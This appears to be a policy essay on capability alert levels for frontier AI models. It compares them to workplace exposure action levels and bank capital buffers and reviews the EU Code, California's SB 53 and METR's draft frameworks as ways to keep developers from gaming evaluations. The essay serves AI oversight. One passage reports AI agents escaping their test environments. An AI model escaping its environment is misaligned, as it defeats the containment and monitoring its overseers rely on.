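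The middle column below shows the results of this calculation for other amounts of variation. The last column gives the manual's estimates for a worker whose single reading was half the limit, except in the first row, which gives the 5% target.

| GSD | Action level needed, as a share of the limit | Chance that at least 5% of days are over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1.3 | About 0.4 | 17% |
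| 1.5 | About 0.25 | 47% |
| 2.0 | About 0.1 | 72% |
| 3.0 | About 0.03 | 83% |

An action level of half the limit is low enough only if exposure hardly varies, and Leidel and colleagues knew that it usually varies more. They wrote that very few workplaces were likely to have a GSD below 1.22. The 1975 report had collected 105 values for dusts and other particles, with a median of about 1.65, and 59 for gases and vapours, with a median of about 1.55. These values combine variation between days, between workers and within a day, so they are only a rough guide. But at a GSD near those medians, an employer would need an action level of about a fifth to a quarter of the limit.

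NIOSH had considered setting a separate action level for each worker, based on how much that worker's exposure varied. It rejected the idea because employers would have had to take too many samples to measure that variation. The single action level, half the exposure limit, was a compromise between protecting workers and burdening employers. If a worker's daily exposures have a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, one measurement just under half the limit leaves nearly an even chance that the worker exceeds the limit on at least 5% of days, and the employer doesn't have to keep measuring.

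The calculation also assumes that exposure fluctuates around a stable average. Leidel and colleagues pointed out that exposure can rise for reasons the model leaves out, such as doors being closed for the winter, a ventilation failure, or a change in the plant's process. The British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Testing Compliance with OELs for Airborne Substances* (2022) calls the 1977 manual "pioneering" but notes that it and later guides each became outdated fairly soon, as researchers learned more about how exposure behaves.

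The model assumes that the employer picks the day at random, so it allows for bad luck but not for deliberate selection. With a GSD of 1.5, an employer who measured on ten days and reported only the lowest result would typically make exposure look a little over half its usual level. A worker who was usually near the limit could then appear to be close to the action level. The proposed rules tried to prevent this by requiring a measurement that represented the worker's maximum eight-hour average. Readings clustered just under half the limit would suggest that employers were choosing their days, but the NIOSH calculation can't show whether they do, because it assumes random selection.

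### What carries over to AI developers

NIOSH chose an acceptable risk, estimated how much exposure varies, and then calculated the gap between the warning level and the limit. That order is the most useful part of its method to borrow. Anyone can check the calculation and see that a warning level of half the limit is too high for most workplaces. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published such a derivation for its buffer. An AI developer could state what chance of missing a dangerous model it would accept, even if its estimates of the other quantities were poor.

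Factory exposure varies around a stable average, as the NIOSH calculation assumes, but AI capability mostly goes up. A developer that copied the calculation would account for noise in its tests and differences between users, but it would still have to add room for capability growth.

A concentration of solvent in the air means the same thing in every factory, and banks calculate their capital ratios under common rules, whereas AI developers use different tests and score them differently. But capital ratios also depend on risk weights, which are partly a matter of judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* describes a series of US proposals and final rules since 2025 that would, taken together, reduce the capital banks have to hold. Regulators can do this by lowering the required ratio or by changing how banks weight their assets. An AI developer can likewise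 move a threshold or change the test.

Regulators set and change the rules for banks, while AI developers set and change most of their own. One of the Basel buffers varies from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on whether credit is growing too fast. National authorities have to announce increases in advance, normally by up to a year, explain their decisions, and report at least once a year even if they leave the buffer unchanged. Google has no such duties when it updates an alert threshold.

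**Outside inspection.** In its technical manual, OSHA tells inspectors to plan air sampling before a visit and to identify the workers likely to have the highest exposure. An employer that measured only on quiet days would risk an inspector finding a different result. BOHS adds that well-trained enforcers consider how well an employer controls exposure in practice, as well as the measurements. Outside testers examine some AI models, but usually at the developer's invitation, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

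Bank supervisors also review what a bank plans to do after a warning. As Couaillier and colleagues explain, a European bank approaching the buffer must give its supervisor a plan to rebuild its capital. If the supervisor disagrees with the plan, it can order the bank to raise capital within a set period and restrict payouts further. Google's response plan has a similar purpose, but no supervisor has to approve it.

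Economists could measure the effect of the bank buffers because they had data on millions of loans, and because banks above and below the buffer threshold lent to similar customers. There are so few frontier models that a statistical study would probably miss the effect of an alert level, even if it changed developers' behaviour as much as the buffer changed lending in Europe.

Banks face stronger legal penalties than AI developers for crossing a warning level. Payout limits take effect automatically when a bank enters its buffer, and regulators can treat a US bank below the minimum as insolvent. California requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks, but this does little to strengthen an alert if the developer decides the consequences only after it is triggered. Weak penalties also give developers little reason to game the alerts, so AI companies may not try as hard to avoid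 them as banks do to stay out of their buffers until alerts have real consequences.

Two other differences affect how developers are likely to behave. A bank that has dipped into its buffer looks weak, but an AI model that passes a cyber alert level looks impressive as well as risky, so its developer may be less embarrassed to report it. A bank can also rebuild its capital, and a factory can fix its ventilation and stop measuring after two low readings. A developer can't expect its next model to be less capable than the last, so an alert will normally stay on unless the company changes the alert level or how it tests.

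## Rules that make an alert level harder to game

A developer can keep a model below an alert level by eliciting its capabilities weakly, using an easy test, testing late, interpreting the results generously or redefining the level. No single rule prevents all five. For example, better elicitation doesn't stop a company from moving the threshold, and a public record of changes to the threshold doesn't show whether testers gave up early. But most of the remedies already exist in law, in METR's model policies or in commitments that developers made and later dropped.

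### Safety margins in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as CBRN attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on dangerous capabilities.

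For each of the main risks, a company that signs the Code has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model", so a company whose model reaches its top tier has to define another. The Code doesn't require a warning tier below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so a company could comply with a single tier set exactly at that level.

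However, the company has to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the testers missed some of its capabilities, and that the safeguards fail. The first two roughly match G and E in the earlier rule for buffer width. The third has no counterpart because that rule assumed that finished safeguards work.

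The Code gives no number for the margin, so a developer could choose a very thin one. But the developer would have to defend that choice in a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must describe the margins, give all the relevant test results, and explain how the testers elicited and scored them. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples make weak elicitation riskier for the developer, because a reader can see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken.

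The Code has a separate rule to allow time for building safeguards. If a risk is acceptable now but it is "reasonably foreseeable" that it will soon become unacceptable, the company must act before continuing development, release or use. This duty works like an alert level triggered by a forecast. A low score on one test may not be enough to avoid it, because training plans and past trends also affect what is foreseeable. Its weakness is that the Code doesn't define "soon".

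Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. This takes little extra work, since companies plan their models well in advance, and it helps against delayed tests and biased readings. Suppose a company forecasts a 70% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, and then reports that it didn't. One miss wouldn't prove anything, since an accurate forecaster would miss 30% of the time. But an accurate forecaster would miss three years in a row less than 3% of the time, so the AI Office would then have good reason to examine the tests. A company could avoid this by making its forecasts too low, but it would then have to keep its forecasts and test results consistent.

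A less noticeable rule, which may be just as useful, requires the Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for safety would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of them occurs. If a company wrote, for example, that its case depends on the model completing none of a set of simulated attacks, it would find it much harder to dismiss the first success as unimportant. But the company writes the conditions itself and can choose weaker ones for its next model.

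### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

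The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, 3% would be €3 billion, which is enough to influence a developer's decision about whether to hide a result, though the deterrent still depends on the chance of getting caught.

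The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

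In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a bad sign for alert levels, which are harder for outsiders to observe than a break-in at another company.

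As far as is known, by late November 2026 the Commission's enforcement against these developers had gone no further than asking questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to use evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. After four months it is too early to call the Code ineffective, but nobody outside the companies has yet shown that the required margins are wide enough.

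### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 relies mainly on publication. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to redefine an alert level, because a company that loosens a threshold after an alert must explain why while people still remember the alert.

The law covers changes to a company's published policy, so it does little to constrain alert thresholds that the policy leaves out. Google can move its unpublished alert thresholds without editing its framework, and arguably wouldn't owe anyone a justification.

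New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish and follow a safety policy. Neither law requires a threshold below the critical level or a minimum distance between the two.

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Level below the critical one | Not required | Not required, though a framework may have several tiers |
| Safety margin | Required, with no figure | Not mentioned |
| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not required |
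| Changes to the framework | A changelog that says how and why | A public justification within 30 days |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The framework, with redactions |

The two approaches complement each other fairly well. The AI Office gets the full framework and the Model Report, which it needs to judge a safety margin, but the public may see only a summary. California gives the public more of the policy but less of the evidence behind it.

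California's law could also come to require alert levels indirectly. In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, METR quotes the law's requirement that developers describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If all the leading companies used alert levels, a developer without them would have to explain why. No such consensus exists now, since Anthropic no longer has a formal alert level and OpenAI's framework has only High and Critical.

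### Outside testers and the access they need

An outside tester can prevent both weak elicitation and generous interpretations of the results, because a bad result doesn't hurt the tester. This only works if the tester can test the model as thoroughly as the developer could. A tester who gets the public version for three days will mostly measure how well the model refuses requests.

Under the Code, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the reasoning it writes out before answering and, where appropriate, its internal activations. They should also get past test results, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the scores. The Code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks. It also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission,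 which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

Signatories have to bring in qualified outside evaluators for the full assessment before release, unless they can't find any despite an early search, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify for the second exception, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

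That second exception is sensible for small updates, but it makes a more demanding test depend on the result of an easier one. A developer that understates its benchmark scores also avoids the outsiders who might have noticed. The Code limits this risk by requiring a wide margin for measurement error and by including benchmarks of general ability, on which companies usually want to do well.

Timing is a bigger problem for alert levels. During training, the Code requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations, at trigger points the company chooses. These evaluations are the most likely to give an early warning, but the Code exempts them from its standards for elicitation and outside testing. Outside testers come in for the full assessment, when the model may already be near the critical level and the company has a launch date.

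Embedded evaluators could fill this gap. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. To run early-warning tests, the evaluators would need copies of the model saved during training, advance notice of large training runs, and permission to fine-tune the model and choose their own tests. They would also need the developer's complete test records, because a company that runs a test five times could otherwise show them only the lowest result. Finally, they would need to be able to report an alert to someone outside the company, because otherwise they could only observe while the developer decided alone.

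The main drawback is the security risk. Each person with access to a model without safeguards adds a way for it to leak, and the Code instructs companies to take this into account. Evaluators also find it harder to stay independent the longer they work alongside the developer's staff. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which would seem to rule out a firm that earns most of its income from one AI company. A regulator could go further and choose the evaluator itself, so that evaluators could not win business through a reputation for leniency.

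Access has so far depended heavily on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. With its August powers, the AI Office no longer has to wait for an offer, provided it has the staff to use them.

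### METR's pre-hazard thresholds

METR's template for companies behind the frontier combines several of these remedies. A company follows light rules until a model reaches any one of a set of low scores on cheap benchmarks. METR calls these scores pre-hazard thresholds.

A low alert threshold is the first protection against gaming. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. If a company set its threshold at 15%, a model as good as o1 would have to score more than 18 points lower to stay under it, and it is hard to lower a score that much by skipping a prompting technique. The drawback is that many harmless models will go through thorough tests.

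The company's response to reaching an alert level is fixed in advance. A named person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company, and the stricter rules apply immediately. The company must then test directly for the dangerous capabilities. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting those tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can. Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google's current one have no such deadline.

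The template also requires an internal committee and an outside organisation to review the report and decide which capabilities the tests have ruled out, so the company doesn't interpret the results alone. The company can't train its leading model further until an outside party approves a written case that the next step is safe.

To discourage redefinition, METR has the company publish two sets of scores. The first set contains the scores below which the company is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and the second is its best guess at how a dangerous model would score. The difference is the buffer. If a company published 40% and 60% and later raised the first figure to 55%, readers would see the buffer shrink from 20 points to 5. The company also has to log such changes and justify them publicly.

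The template also has weaknesses. The company sets the marks, picks the auditor, and can change the marks with its own committee's approval. An outside veto over training is also a lot to ask of a business. METR calls many of the details illustrative and warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for the leading developers. Marks set below the models of early 2024 would be useless to those companies, since every new model would exceed them. But the deadline, the published pair of scores and the outside review would work just as well for them.

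### Fixed consequences and poor tests

Deciding the consequences before a test makes it harder for a developer to explain away the result. It doesn't prevent weak elicitation, and may encourage it, because the developer knows what a high score will trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the consequences of an alert in advance, but the company has since dropped that approach. Google writes its response plan after an alert.

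Developers reasonably object that a bad test will often trigger a fixed rule. In the earlier example of a noisy test, an alert level low enough to catch 95% of dangerous models also flagged more than a third of models well below the dangerous level, and a fixed rule could stop training for all of them. Tests also become outdated within a year or so, and a rule tied to an old one would eventually stop training for every new model. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer for a related reason.

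But this is mainly an argument against attaching disruptive consequences to a simple test. A developer could commit in advance to the less disruptive steps and leave the rest open. An alert would automatically start a better test, set a date for the result and notify an outsider, none of which does much harm if the alarm is false. The more disruptive steps would follow only if the better test couldn't rule out danger. The developer could still choose its safeguards, but it would have to act on the alert.

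A rule can also specify in advance what evidence would lift an alert. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written with the EU Code in mind, does this for chemical and biological weapons. It starts from Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three models whose developers took precautions in case the models had reached a dangerous level. Any model that does about as well as these on the biology benchmarks counts as dangerous unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with people, suggests otherwise.

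Under that rule, Google DeepMind would have had to presume that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the dangerous tier, because the model scored at least about as well as Deep Think on the published quizzes. The company could then have used its laboratory trial to argue that the model hadn't reached it, and might well have succeeded, but it couldn't have changed the threshold. The drawback is that the threshold depends on how cautious three companies happened to be in 2025, so if they were too cautious, everyone who adopts the rule will be too.

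### Smaller steps

Graduated duties reduce the reward for hiding a model, since no single result triggers every duty at once. In the two-line model, this helped mostly when staff would resist a small temptation but not a large one. Google's TCLs are the closest existing example, though they cover only two areas.

METR's draft spreads the duties over the life of a model instead of adding more capability levels. For AI research, its tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed. The company needs strong security before it develops such a model. Before using the model internally, it has to limit and monitor what the model can do, and get a safety case approved by its board and a third party. When it releases the model, it has to start monitoring outside use. Because the security has to be in place before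 the model exists, the company has to forecast when it will need it, much as it would with an alert level.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported a similar recommendation from a meeting of experts. Developers would estimate a system's tier before training, keep reclassifying it, including after release, and match their measures to the tier each time. This means more work and more judgements that a developer could skew. But a company that understates a model's tier early on has to keep doing so at every later step, in front of more people.

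Frequent light tests would also leave less room for delay. A later version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests running them at every twofold increase in effective compute, after every training stage except the first, and before the model gets new tools or more teams start using it. These triggers are tied to decisions that leave a record, so an auditor could check whether the company skipped a test.

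### Old and new tests side by side

A company that wants to change an alert level could first run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers learn that the change alters its alert status. They can then judge the company's reasons, which a changelog alone wouldn't let them do.

Running the old tests alongside the new ones adds little cost, because the old tests already exist and are usually cheaper. Google DeepMind did something close to this for cyber when it reported Gemini 3 Pro's results on both the original challenges and the new simulated attacks. It didn't do so when it redefined its CBRN critical level. The EU Code requires developers to explain such changes, but not to provide a comparison.

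Sometimes a developer has good reason to retire an old test, for example because its answers have leaked into training data. The developer could say so and show the evidence, but it shouldn't be able to retire the test and clear the alert in the same step. The old alert would stay in force until at least one model had results on both the old test and its replacement.

### Testing the critical level without an alert

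If developers ran the thorough tests on every major model, suppressing an alert wouldn't let them avoid those tests. The Code comes close to this by requiring a full assessment before any release, although a company can reuse earlier work that still applies. A model that isn't released may get only the lighter tests. This is a serious omission for AI research, where the danger can begin with internal use.

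Four weeks of expert time for each risk is a lot for a model that is probably harmless, and trials with human volunteers take longer still. A cheaper option is to test at random. If an outside body randomly picked one in three of the models that hadn't triggered an alert and gave them the full tests, a developer that hid three dangerous models in a row would escape detection only about 30% of the time. The developer would also have to decide how to test each model before knowing whether anyone would check. None of the frameworks or laws discussed here includes random testing of this kind, although tax authorities have long used random audits for the same purpose.
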